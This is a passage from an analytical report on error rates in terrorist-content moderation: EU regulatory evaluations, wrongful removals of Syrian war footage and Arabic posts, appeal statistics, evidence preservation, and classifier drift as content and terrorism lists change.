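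EDRi suspected that SoundCloud rejected most appeals because it judged them against its own terms as well as the law. This is possible, since the regulation encourages services to consider both. Another explanation is that most of the 100 tracks were propaganda. A list of the grounds for rejection would help distinguish between the two explanations.

Measuring the real error share would not have been difficult. If experts had listened to 1,000 randomly chosen removals and found 50 lawful ones, they could have estimated the share at 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The regulation requires services to keep removed items for six months, which is long enough for such a review. But services may keep them only for complaints, court cases and terrorism investigations, so an auditor might need a new legal basis.

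In late 2024 Ireland's media regulator declared four much larger services exposed. By the end of that year TikTok had received 191 removal orders, X 43, Facebook 33 and Instagram 23. Their duty to take specific measures began in 2025, so their reports for 2024 contain no results. Several officials told FRA that two orders were a low threshold for a large platform, where some terrorist content is almost inevitable. A company can stay below that threshold by removing more borderline material before it receives an order, and neither the company nor an authority would record the extra mistakes as an effect of the regulation.

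### What experts told the Fundamental Rights Agency

FRA interviewed 62 people from national authorities, hosting services, universities and civil society groups. It also did desk research in all 27 member states and used data from Europol. FRA did not test any tool or re-examine removed posts, and it does not claim that its interviewees are representative. The study is therefore good evidence of how mistakes arise, but not of how often they occur.

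Some of the pressure comes from the one-hour deadline. One company said it always removed items first and reviewed them afterwards. Staff at some large companies tried to assess content first, but usually had to remove it before the authority answered their questions. Smaller companies tended to trust the authority.

Interviewees thought that people overestimated automated tools, although the tools had improved. FRA reports that the tools make more mistakes on videos than on images, especially on livestreams, and that text and speech carry the highest risk of false positives. Older classifiers handle context badly, so they mistake sarcasm or a historical reference for a call to violence. A model that reacts to an organisation's name may flag a news report about the Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan. Large language models may handle context better.

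GIFCT says its members send hash matches to a human reviewer, but interviewees told FRA that companies automatically took down matches with known terrorist content, including altered versions. If that is the usual practice, companies remove lawful copies of propaganda without human review.

Items that authorities report go straight to in-house experts, but human review of other flags may also be weak. Outsourced moderators sometimes have 10 to 20 seconds per decision and a quota on how many cases they can pass to specialists. The few thousand removal orders therefore get far more scrutiny than the much larger number of automated flags, so most wrong removals probably come from the flags.

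Some mistakes never reach the complaint figures. During events such as large protests, a company may remove everything its tools flag as suspicious and review it up to 24 hours later. If it then restores a lawful post without being asked, it has no complaint to report, even though the post was unavailable during the event. Some companies automatically close an appeal after about 48 hours if nobody has dealt with it, and the post stays down. If a company blocks a user's whole account, the user may be unable to complain.

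National authorities are supposed to check that specific measures respect users' rights. Some officials said their national law did not give them this task, and others doubted they had the training for it. The services' own reports don't make up for this. Many do not separate terrorism from broader categories such as "public security", or content the company found itself from content referred to it. Some are visible only to the service's users.

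FRA concluded that the system creates a risk of over-removal, which is higher for Muslims and Arabic speakers. It wants services to use common categories, report referrals separately, and break figures down by region and language. It also suggested that countries regularly review their orders and referrals for discrimination, which is the only one of these proposals that would require someone to look at the items again.

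### The Dutch evaluation

A Dutch study published six months later found no sign of systematic over-removal. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), commissioned by the government research centre WODC, examines the work of the ATKM, the Dutch authority for terrorist and child abuse material. Ecorys, which had also worked on the Commission's study, conducted the evaluation between December 2025 and July 2026. Its researchers reviewed documents, held 28 interviews, reconstructed the authority's procedure step by step in a workshop, and compared it with the procedures in Germany, Ireland and Sweden.

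The ATKM issued about 330 removal orders in 2024 and 2025, and companies obeyed almost all of them within an hour. Its staff search for terrorist content by hand. In principle, several reviewers assess each item and explicitly consider freedom of expression. About three quarters of the items they identify never lead to an order, because they are extremist but do not clearly meet the legal definition or because they have already disappeared.

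This suggests a careful authority, but it is not evidence about classifiers, because the ATKM had no automated detection tools. The authority also had not declared any service exposed, so it had not required any company to take specific measures. WODC acknowledges as a further limit that nobody had objected to or appealed against an order, so no court had checked how the authority applied the definition. The interviewees came from authorities, companies, civil society and universities, and none were interviewed as users whose posts had been removed.

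Independent experts could have settled the question for these orders. At half an hour each, one lawyer could read all 330 in about 165 hours. If the lawyer found no errors by the authority, that finding would reflect one person's judgment but have no sampling uncertainty.

WODC recommends automated detection as a strategic priority, because manual searching limits how much the ATKM can find and leaves evenings and weekends uncovered. It also advises the government to study whether the ATKM could use referrals and act on borderline content. These changes would make errors more likely, but the errors would be easier to count if the ATKM recorded why its reviewers rejected each automated flag. The present figure of three quarters can't be used to estimate a future tool's precision, because it includes both lawful items and terrorist content that somebody else had already removed.

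No one knows how much terrorist content the ATKM misses. There was no baseline measurement, and WODC thinks the ATKM and its European counterparts probably find only part of what is online.

The Dutch figures also suggest that use of the regulation is growing quickly. The ATKM issued about 20% of all EU orders in 2024 and 2025, which implies a total of about 1,650 for those two years. The Commission's count of 3,400 also includes roughly 330 orders from late 2023, which leaves about 1,400 for the first ten months of 2026, about twice the previous monthly rate.

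### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's general law on online platforms and covers all illegal content. Article 15 requires all but small companies to describe their automated moderation in transparency reports and to publish indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official language of the member states. Companies first had to use the Commission's common template in reports due in early 2026.

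Even with a common template, the figures aren't comparable if companies calculate them differently. Suppose a service's tool screens a million uploads in six months and removes 10,000, including 1,000 that broke no rule. It misses 6,000 that did. Users appeal against 400 removals, and the company reinstates 200 items. Each of the five figures in the table could be presented as the tool's error rate.

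| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Reinstated items as a share of appeals | 50% |
| Wrong removals as a share of all removals | 10% |
| Reinstated items as a share of all removals | 2% |
| Wrong removals and misses as a share of all uploads | 0.7% |
| Wrong removals as a share of all uploads | 0.1% |

A company that published 2% would seem to have a much better tool than one that published 10%, even if the tools were identical. Calculating the 10% requires checking a random sample of removals, while the 2% requires only appeal records. A company could lower its appeal-based rate by making appeals harder, without making fewer mistakes.

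Appeal figures can therefore change with the design of a form. Meta has committed to giving Facebook and Instagram users easily accessible complaint systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA*. If appeals there increase, the simpler procedure may be the cause. The Commission is also reviewing the Act as a whole, and the review, which opened on 4 December, will cover companies' complaint handling, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

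Meta's precision figures pool all of its policies. They show an error share of 8% to 9% in mid-2026, which corresponds to the 10% row of the table. A platform with narrower rules could publish a similar figure for a very different set of decisions. To compare two platforms on terrorism, a reader would need each platform's figure for that category alone, the rule its reviewers applied, and how it chose its sample.

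The Act's breakdown by language does not have to include Arabic, which is not an official language of any member state, although FRA's interviewees described it as especially prone to false positives. For small languages, the figures may be based on very few items. If a company checks 40 removals in Maltese and finds four wrong, the error share is 10%, but the true value could be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. Pictures and instrumental music have no language, and companies may assign them one based on the caption or the user's settings, or assign none.

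### Why a proactive rate is not precision

Companies have often preferred to publish their proactive rate, which compares what they found themselves with what users reported. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and the two rates can move in opposite directions.

Suppose the service in the table also removes 200 items after users report them. Its proactive rate is then 10,000 out of 10,200, or 98.0%. If an update doubles the tool's wrong removals from 1,000 to 2,000 and changes nothing else, the proactive rate rises to 98.2%, while the tool's precision falls from 90% to 82%. If the company instead eliminated every wrong removal, the proactive rate would fall to 97.8%.

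Police referrals add another uncertainty, because they are not user reports and a company could count the resulting removals as proactive unless its definition rules this out. Europol's platform handled almost 190,000 referrals in just over three years, so how these removals are counted could noticeably affect the proactive rate of a small service that finds little by itself.

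## Whose lawful content is removed by mistake?

War reporters, human rights archivists, researchers and people who write in Arabic probably have lawful posts removed under terrorism rules far more often than other users. Their posts often contain what classifiers and reviewers look for, such as weapons, bodies, militants' flags and the names of banned groups. Archivists have documented the loss of hundreds of thousands of videos, mostly from the Syrian civil war. But no platform or government appears to have published a false positive rate for any of these groups, and most counts mix wrongful removals with other losses.

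### Why errors cluster on some users

A human rights group's copy of an execution video contains the same frames as the militants' copy. Any legal exemption for journalism depends on who posted the video and why, which a classifier can't determine from the file.

Human reviewers make similar mistakes. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, in a 2019 report for EFF, the Syrian Archive and the video advocacy group WITNESS, described how Facebook removed an Emirati journalist's satirical picture of Hezbollah's leader overlaid with a rainbow flag. The company told moderators to take down most images of terrorist leaders' faces. It also deleted a group campaigning for Chechen independence, although its training manuals listed that cause as allowed.

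An average error rate can hide such a concentration. The table gives invented figures for a service with a million harmless uploads.

| Uploaders | Harmless uploads | Wrong flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People documenting a war | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 998,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |

The developer could truthfully publish an error rate of 0.02% even if the tool wrongly flagged one in 20 of the war videos, 250 times the average. If the developer then halved the errors for everyone else, the published rate would fall to 0.015%, but the people documenting the war would have just as many videos wrongly flagged. The Home Office's 0.005% is the same kind of average, and its tool's error rate on war footage is unknown.

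Account penalties widen the difference. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat complained in 2017 that "a few videos get wrongly flagged and a whole channel is deleted", according to ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*. Suppose the service in the table deletes any channel with three flagged videos. A war channel with 100 harmless videos would have an 88% chance of deletion, against about one in six million for any other channel of that size. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice the videos on one channel resemble each other, so some war channels would get dozens of flags and others none.

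### YouTube and the Syrian war

YouTube began using machine learning to look for extremist videos in June 2017, and channels about the Syrian war soon started to disappear. Hadi al-Khatib, a co-founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of crimes by all sides, reviewed around 900 groups and individuals. He found that YouTube had shut some 180 Syria-related channels since June, according to The New Arab. In September, Arab News' *History of Syria's war at risk as YouTube reins in content* (2017) reported that YouTube had restored about 20 of the channels, with some 400,000 videos, and was still deciding on another 150,000. The Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) put the number of closures at 900, probably mistaking the number al-Khatib reviewed for the number YouTube shut.

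YouTube removed a Bellingcat channel and videos by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes. It later restored the Airwars videos with an 18+ age rating. Middle East Eye, which lost several videos of its own, reported that YouTube had removed footage used in the court case of Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who leaked military files, and footage of Islamic State destroying ancient artefacts.

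The 400,000 restored videos came from about 20 channels, an average of 20,000 each. Closing one channel can remove thousands of videos that no classifier flagged, so the total measures how much content was removed rather than how many separate mistakes were made.

The timing suggests that the new classifier was at fault, but human reviewers may also have been. Until 2020 YouTube said that people checked videos flagged as terrorist before it removed them, according to *Video Unavailable*, a 2020 Human Rights Watch report on the loss of war crimes evidence. If YouTube followed that procedure in 2017, its staff approved many of the errors. In March 2020, during the pandemic, YouTube began letting software remove some videos without review, and later acknowledged that it was removing more content that might not break its rules.

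Some of the losses had nothing to do with classifiers. Columbia Journalism Review's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019) reported that supporters of the Syrian government falsely flagged videos to get them taken down. In 2014 Facebook removed a Syrian activist's photographs of a bombed bakery because users had complained that they were too gory. By the time he learned of the removal, Islamic State had burned his office and his other copies. Nobody appears to have traced any of the Syrian removals to a hash match.

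The Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 YouTube videos by March 2021, according to Rudaw's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021). This is the most reliable figure for wrongful removals, because YouTube agreed to put the videos back.

### Counting what has vanished

The Syrian Archive estimates losses by comparing its saved copies with what is still online. Kayyali (2022), in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media*, describes this method for Mnemonic, the archive's parent organisation. In April 2020, Human Rights Watch similarly rechecked every Facebook, Twitter and YouTube link it had cited since 2007 to support allegations of abuse. The table gives its results alongside the counts for Mnemonic's Syrian and Yemeni archives up to June 2020.

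| Collection | Items | No longer available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, cited links | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These shares are not error rates, because users also delete their own posts or make them private, and people in a war zone may do so for safety. Human Rights Watch acknowledged this, and could rarely tell from the error messages why a post had disappeared. In addition, some of the archived videos are militants' propaganda, which a platform may have been right to remove.

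Much of the web disappears without any moderation. *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of the webpages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. That figure includes whole websites that closed, so it is a poor baseline for posts on a large platform. A better baseline would be the rate of loss among Syrian videos of the same age on harmless subjects, such as weddings or football. If 5% of those had disappeared, compared with 21% of the war videos, the 16-point gap would roughly estimate the effect of moderation. Nobody appears to have made this comparison.

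Al Jaloud and colleagues counted 206,077 videos documenting rights violations that had become unavailable on YouTube by May 2019. Of these, 381 documented air strikes on hospitals or other medical facilities. This subset is easier to interpret than the total because few of its videos are likely to be terrorist propaganda, though uploaders may have withdrawn some of them.

### The French notices to the Internet Archive

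In about a week in April 2019, a French police unit wrongly reported at least 550 web addresses to the Internet Archive as terrorist propaganda. The archive is a non-profit library of websites, books and recordings. According to its *Official EU Agencies Falsely Report More Than 550 Archive.org URLs* (2019), the list included the main collection page for all its books. A second French police office gave the archive 24 hours to remove a commentary on the Quran that was also on the first unit's list. The French unit had sent its notices through Europol's application, so they came from a Europol email address, and the archive initially blamed Europol before correcting its post.

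The errors came from an official referral, not from a platform's classifier or a hash match. The French unit did not explain how it had chosen the addresses. One reader of the archive's post noticed that one of the reported papers, on radio spectrum, contained the abbreviation AQPA, and guessed that software had mistaken it for AQAP (al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula). That would explain why the unit reported a physics and engineering text, but it remains a guess.

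The count of wrong notices doesn't show how accurate the unit was, because the archive did not say how many correct ones it received. About 550 wrong notices would be 92% of the total if the unit sent 600 that week, but only 1% if it sent 55,000.

The archive cited the episode to argue against the EU's proposed one-hour deadline, which it said would force it to remove items before reviewing them. At two minutes each, one person would need about 18 hours to check 550 addresses. The deadline in the adopted regulation doesn't apply to referrals like these.

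### What Facebook's own staff found about Arabic

In a December 2020 review of the company's moderation in the Middle East and North Africa, Facebook employees reported that 77% of decisions to flag Arabic posts as terrorist were wrong. The figure became public in October 2021 in documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. WIRED's *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* attributes the errors to algorithms, but *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story in The Independent, attributes them to human moderators. Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

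The 77% must be the share of flags that were wrong, which means a precision of 23%. If it were the false positive rate, Facebook would have been flagging most of what Arabic speakers wrote. WIRED's description of this as worse than a coin flip is misleading, because if 0.1% of posts were terrorist content, flagging posts by coin flip would have a precision of 0.1%. At that base rate and a recall of 60%, a precision of 23% corresponds to a false positive rate of about 0.2%, or one harmless post in 500.

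The damage depends on whether a person caught the wrong flags before Facebook acted on them, so it matters which account of the 77% is right. If moderators made the errors, nobody checked their decisions until the user appealed.

Other findings in the documents do point to reviewer error. Moroccan staff in Casablanca handled most of Facebook's Arabic content and struggled with dialects from elsewhere. Facebook found in an internal investigation that reviewers had wrongly acted against 90% of a set of posts by Hosam El Sokkari, a former head of the BBC's Arabic service. Engineers also had barely enough labelled examples to train and maintain the Arabic classifier.

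The two news reports also differ on appeals. The Independent reported that Facebook had erred in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. WIRED reported that the proportion applied to appeals by owners of disabled advertising accounts. Neither version covers people who never appealed.

### The Oversight Board and the review of May 2021

The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Facebook funds, examined a case in which reviewers had removed an Egyptian user's post sharing an Al Jazeera report on threats by the military wing of Hamas. Facebook had already restored the post, but the Board suggested an independent check of the company's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew. Facebook agreed in October 2021.

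In 2022, BSR, the consultancy that had assessed GIFCT, published a review of Meta's effect on human rights during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. During the fighting, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa after confusing the Jerusalem mosque with a terrorist group. Meta committed to carrying out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four more, and said it would assess whether the other seven were feasible.

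Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, studied posts that Facebook had deleted around the same time. They invited Arabic speakers to submit their deleted posts, received 588 responses in two weeks, and kept the 448 that gave the post in full. Of these, 82% were about the conflict. Ten Arabic speakers then judged each post against Facebook's rules. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53% of the posts, and all ten found none in about 30%, according to the University of Edinburgh's *deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025).

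The university also stated that the reviewers agreed the other posts had broken the rules. That overstates the result, because the remaining 47% would include any post on which the reviewers split five to five.

The sample is not representative of Facebook's removals. The researchers recruited participants through one author's Facebook page during a protest campaign against the company, and people who felt wronged had more reason to take part. Two of the three authors disclosed that they sympathise with the Palestinians. The reviewers may also have been more lenient than Facebook's staff about slogans they hear every day. But leniency alone does not easily explain why all ten agreed on three posts in ten.

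The study can't give a false positive rate either, because nobody knows how many harmless posts the same users published. The 53% amounts to about 237 posts. If the users had written 10,000 harmless posts in that period, the rate would be 2.4%, and if they had written ten million, it would be 0.002%. The archives have the opposite problem, since they have a count of the videos they saved but not of the missing ones that a platform removed.

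### Evidence since the older cases

Much of the evidence is from 2017 to 2021, and both the rules and the tools have changed since. In July 2024 Meta reported that it had lifted its ban on posts containing the Arabic word *shahid*, usually translated as "martyr", unless they broke another rule. *Shahid* is an ordinary word in reports of deaths, so the ban caught many posts that didn't praise anyone. Lifting it should have reduced wrongful removals in Arabic, but Meta doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after comparison.

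Meta's newer language models may handle dialects better than the classifiers of 2020, but the company's precision figures pool all languages, and the EU's breakdown by language can omit Arabic. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights based its 2026 warning about Arabic speakers on interviews.

The International Council on Archives' *News from the ICA Section on Archives and Human Rights* (2025) lists a report that YouTube had erased more than 700 videos documenting alleged Israeli rights violations. Companies can delete accounts because of sanctions as well as classifier decisions, so a count of lost videos is not evidence of software error until someone establishes why they were removed.

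### Appeals

Facebook's figures for the first quarter of 2020, which Human Rights Watch collected, show that appeals correct few mistakes. The last column gives all restored items as a share of removals.

| Category | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Restored without appeal | Total restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 180,100 | 22,900 | 199,200 | 3.5% |
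| Organised hate | 4.7 million | 232,900 | 57,300 | 11,300 | 1.5% |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 1.3 million | 63,600 | 1,100 | 0.7% |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 479,700 | 119,500 | 1,500 | 0.5% |

About 90% of the restored terrorism items were restored without an appeal, presumably because Facebook had found its own mistakes. Counting only successful appeals would have put the share of wrong terrorism removals at 0.4%, but Facebook reversed 3.5%. Some of the restored items may date from an earlier quarter. The true share of errors could also be much higher, since Facebook reversed only the mistakes it noticed.

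Appeals helped people in the Arabic study even less. Two thirds of them appealed, about 300 cases, and only 16 had the restriction on their account lifted.

Some people can't appeal a removal. Islamic State executed the Syrian citizen journalist Al-Mutez Billah in 2014. YouTube deleted his page three years later, and nobody could get it back because he was not alive to appeal. Others get their content back only through publicity. YouTube restored 17 videos by a Syrian student journalist after reporters from the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about them, according to the Taipei Times (2020), although he had not used the company's appeal process. Companies could find such cases by regularly rechecking a random sample of removals, without waiting for a complaint.

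### Trusted archives

A platform can also consult a specialist before it deletes a channel, or give known documentation groups a direct route to its staff. The 650,000 restored Syrian videos show that this can work on a large scale. But it depends on small organisations. In 2017 the Syrian Archive had a team of six and a budget of $96,000, part of it from Google. It also favours people an archive already knows over a bystander with a phone.

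A list of exempt accounts would be riskier, because militants also run media outlets and could pose as reporters. Age limits and warning screens, like those YouTube put on the Airwars videos, are a safer compromise for graphic footage, because a wrong decision then loses the uploader some viewers but leaves the video online.

### Preserving removed videos for courts

Removed videos can be evidence of serious crimes. A Swedish court convicted Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, of taking part in the killing of captured soldiers in 2012. He claimed that the prisoners had first had a lengthy trial, but the chief prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, used YouTube videos and data from a deleted Facebook account to show that no more than 48 hours had passed between the announcement of the attack and the executions. Human Rights Watch knew of at least ten convictions in four European countries in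 which prosecutors had used videos or photographs from social media. The International Criminal Court's warrants for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, issued in 2017 and 2018, relied largely on seven videos posted online.

International investigators have difficulty getting material once a platform has deleted it. They can't issue search warrants, and US law restricts what companies may disclose. Gambia, which had accused Myanmar of genocide, asked a US court for posts that Facebook had removed from Myanmar officials' pages. Facebook objected that handing them over would break the Stored Communications Act, though it did give some preserved data to the UN's investigators for Myanmar in August 2020.

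Human Rights Watch proposed that an independent organisation should store removed evidence, and pointed to the American system for child abuse images. Under that system, companies must remove the images, keep them for 90 days and send copies to a national centre, which may hold them indefinitely. The EU's six-month retention period for terrorist content is too short to preserve evidence of war crimes, because investigations often begin years after the event.

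Kayyali, whose own organisation archives such footage, warned against keeping everything, because a large store of videos showing protesters' and witnesses' faces would be dangerous if a hostile government got into it. Kayyali suggested clear limits on preservation and a tool through which the International Criminal Court and the UN could request specific items.

Preservation would not give a reporter back the audience that a removal took away. But it would make the mistake reversible.

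### The harm done by missed propaganda

Stricter removal also has benefits. Attorps, who needed online videos for his case, told The Intercept that their removal worried him as a prosecutor but left him "a bit relieved" as a citizen, because such videos can disturb viewers and serve as propaganda. Human Rights Watch also says companies should quickly remove posts that could incite violence.

Platforms have missed a lot of extremist content in Arabic-speaking countries and elsewhere. Scott (2021), in *Islamic extremists sidestep Facebook's content police*, reported that Islamic State and Taliban propaganda, including videos of suicide bombings, had circulated for months in Facebook groups, one of which had more than 100,000 members. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, reviewed some of the Haugen documents and concluded that Facebook's software was failing to detect terrorist content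 in Arabic. Nobody knows the totals needed to calculate recall from these reports or a false positive rate from the archives' counts.

The Arabic evidence suggests that Facebook both missed propaganda and removed lawful posts because it had too few labelled examples and too few reviewers who understood the dialects. More of each could have reduced both errors, so the harm of missed propaganda does little to justify the rate at which Facebook removed lawful posts.

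A wrong deletion can also be harder to undo than a missed propaganda video. A reviewer can still delete the missed video later, although some people will have watched it by then, but a wrongly deleted video may have been the only copy. In July 2019 Nick Waters, an investigator at Bellingcat, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that had killed at least 55 civilians, according to Amnesty International. It showed the falling bomb and the children it killed. The video was gone from YouTube the next day, and Waters could not get a copy from the company. He learned in 2020 that the Yemeni Archive had saved one.

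## How does accuracy change as content, law and evasion change?

A tool's measured error rate can be badly out of date within a few years. The best-measured example comes from computer security. Software trained to recognise malicious Android apps from 2013 and 2014 missed about 2% of the malicious apps from that period and 64% of those from 2018 to 2025. Its false alarms became slightly rarer over the same years, so its users would have had little sign that it was missing more malicious apps. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of a terrorist content classifier. The only public figures for the Home Office tool date from early 2018.

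### Four causes of drift

Drift is a change in a classifier's error rates after it has been tested. It can occur when extremists produce new kinds of material, terrorist content becomes rarer or more common, a government changes its list of banned groups, or users learn to avoid detection. The table shows the usual effect of each change on a classifier that is not updated.

| Change | Terrorist items missed | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
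|---|---|---|---|
| New styles, languages or groups | More | Sometimes more | Usually falls |
| Terrorist content becomes rarer | Same share | Same share | Falls |
| A government bans a group | More | Same or slightly fewer | Same or slightly higher |
| A government lifts a ban | Little change | More | Falls |
| Users learn to evade the tool | More | Little change | Falls |

Classifiers mostly err on new material by failing to detect it. When a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in March 2019, Facebook's software did not detect the broadcast. The company said that its systems needed many examples of a type of video to learn from, and that such footage was rare. It also had to avoid flagging thousands of livestreamed video games, which can look similar. A developer who rushes to train a classifier to detect a new style of material may therefore add false positives.

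Words change their meaning too. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which in Britain went from a kind of ham to a political insult. A classifier trained on older text may treat the insult as food. Extremist slang probably changes at least as fast. De Kock and colleagues tested language models on the vocabulary of two extremist forums and called that vocabulary very dynamic. They acknowledged that they had not accounted for time, although their posts ran from 2018 to 2024. They also thought their expert labellers might be biased towards recent usage, which would make the labels for the oldest posts the least reliable.

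A hash list's accuracy changes differently from a classifier's. The list keeps finding copies of the files it contains, so its recall on those files need not fall. But as groups release new material, the list covers a shrinking share of all propaganda unless someone keeps adding to it.

### When terrorist content becomes rarer

A classifier can become much less useful without getting any worse at telling propaganda from other material. Suppose a service receives a million uploads a month, and its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. In January, 1,000 uploads are terrorist content. By June, the group behind most of that content has lost its media team, and the number of terrorist uploads has fallen to 100.

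| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist uploads | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 500 | 500 |
| Precision | 64% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 99.94% | 99.95% |

As in the Home Office example, the number of wrong flags barely changes when the base rate falls. The number of correct flags falls to a tenth, so precision drops from 64% to 15%. Accuracy rises slightly because there are fewer terrorist items to miss.

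Reviewers who confirmed about two in three flags in January confirm one in seven in June, and they may start to dismiss flags by habit. If the service deletes flagged items automatically, most of its deletions in June are wrong. It could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would miss more of the remaining propaganda.

After a major attack, thousands of people share the same footage, and precision rises for a few weeks although nobody has improved the tool. A company that compared that quarter with the previous one would appear to have made progress.

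The June figures could also mean that the tool is missing more terrorist content. If the service still received 1,000 terrorist uploads but the tool's recall had dropped from 90% to 9%, the tool would also have made 90 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. The flagged items alone can't show whether most of the propaganda has gone or 910 terrorist items a month are staying online. The service can find out only by having experts look for terrorist content among the uploads that the tool did not flag.

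Harmless uploads hardly vary as a share of the total, so a rise in wrong flags per million uploads means that the false positive rate has gone up. A monitoring team should therefore record wrong flags per million uploads alongside precision.

### Changes to the terrorism lists

A government can change a classifier's error rates overnight by changing the law. Britain, for example, banned the direct-action protest group Palestine Action. Inviting support for a banned group is an offence under the Terrorism Act 2000, so a post urging people to support Palestine Action could be lawful before the ban and terrorism content after it.

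The dates come from Keenan and Smith's *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* (2026) and The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The last column assumes that the post breaks no other law.

| Date | Event | Correct label for a post urging support |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 July 2025 | The group is legal | Harmless |
| 5 July 2025 | The ban takes effect | Terrorism content |
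| February 2026 | The High Court finds the ban unlawful | In doubt until the appeal |
| June 2026 | The Court of Appeal upholds the ban | Terrorism content |
| 5 November 2026 | The Supreme Court reserves its judgment | Terrorism content, unless the court overturns the ban |

Even the starting date of a ban is easy to get wrong. According to an order of the Court of Appeal (2026), the Home Secretary made the decision on 14 May 2025 and again on 20 June. The Home Office's public list, *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2013), did not include the group until 11 July, six days after the ban began. Labellers who relied on the list would have marked illegal posts from those six days as harmless.

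A classifier trained before July 2025 learned from examples in which support for Palestine Action was labelled harmless, if its training data included any. It would miss most of the newly illegal posts until somebody relabelled the old examples and retrained it. A hash list would have no entries for the group, because companies had no reason to collect its material. A language model that follows a written policy is quicker to update, though it may still have learned from older text that the group is an ordinary protest movement.

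The change also affected the amount of illegal material. Police in Great Britain made 3,034 terrorism-related arrests in 2025, 2,779 of them linked to support for Palestine Action, according to the Home Office's *Counter-terrorism disruptive powers report 2025 (accessible)* (2026). The other 255 were close to the previous year's total of 250. Arrests are a poor measure of online posts, because many protesters invited arrest by holding signs in public. But if illegal posts had followed the same pattern, a tool that caught 94% of the older kinds and none of the new ones would have had a recall of about 8%.

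Retraining would bring its own errors, because a tool that learned the group's name and symbols would probably flag a great deal of news and argument. Criticism of the ban is lawful, but it uses nearly the same words as support for the group. The Jewish Chronicle reported from the Supreme Court hearing that, in the government's assessment, only three of the group's 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism, so most of the footage of its protests doesn't look like terrorism.

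The court case could make past labels wrong, which ordinary changes in content don't do. Keenan and Smith point out that if the ban was unlawful, the pending charges against protesters lapse. A test set that experts labelled correctly in autumn 2025 would then contain errors from its first day, and companies' precision figures for several past quarters would be too high. No ruling appears to have followed the hearing.

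The UK banned two other groups at the same time, the Maniacs Murder Cult and the Russian Imperial Movement. Both are white supremacist, and a classifier trained mainly on jihadist material would probably detect little of what they publish.

### Groups that leave a list

Lifting a ban on a group creates false positives in old data. The Islamist group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) overthrew Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president. The US State Department revoked the group's designation as a foreign terrorist organisation in July 2025, and the British government lifted its ban later that year. For some months in between, a post supporting HTS was illegal in Britain although the American designation no longer applied.

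Britain had listed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) since 2017 as another name for al-Qaeda, according to the government's announcement, *UK removes Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham from terrorist organisation list*. Labellers who followed the British list may have filed HTS videos under al-Qaeda for eight years. In that case, a developer can't remove HTS from the training data by deleting one category, because the label doesn't distinguish the two groups. If nobody cleans the data, the tool may keep flagging statements by what is now the Syrian government.

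Stored hashes are even harder to correct. Because almost no hashes in GIFCT's database had an ideology label in 2022, a member company might have no way to search for the HTS entries. Even if it found them, it could not confidently delete them all, because a video that encourages suicide bombings remains illegal whoever made it. Someone has to review each file again, which is possible only if the company has kept it.

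In February 2025 the US State Department added eight criminal organisations, most of them Mexican drug cartels, to its list of foreign terrorist organisations. Cartel videos have little in common with Islamic State's, so a classifier trained on jihadist propaganda lost recall when measured against the new list, even though neither the software nor what people posted had changed.

Two countries can put the same body in different legal categories. The United States has listed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) as a foreign terrorist organisation since 2019. Britain outlawed support for it in July 2026 under new powers against foreign state-backed activity, according to the Home Office's *Support for IRGC outlawed in crackdown on foreign state proxies* (2026). Testers can't assume that a post breaking the British law counts as terrorism content. They would have to check whether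 their test's definition covers the offence.

Developers could make all of these changes with little work if they labelled each item with the group, the date and what the post does, such as praising an attack or reporting one. When the list changes, they could then change a rule and apply it to every old example at once. If the only labels are "terrorist" and "harmless", experts have to review the whole collection.

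### How to measure drift

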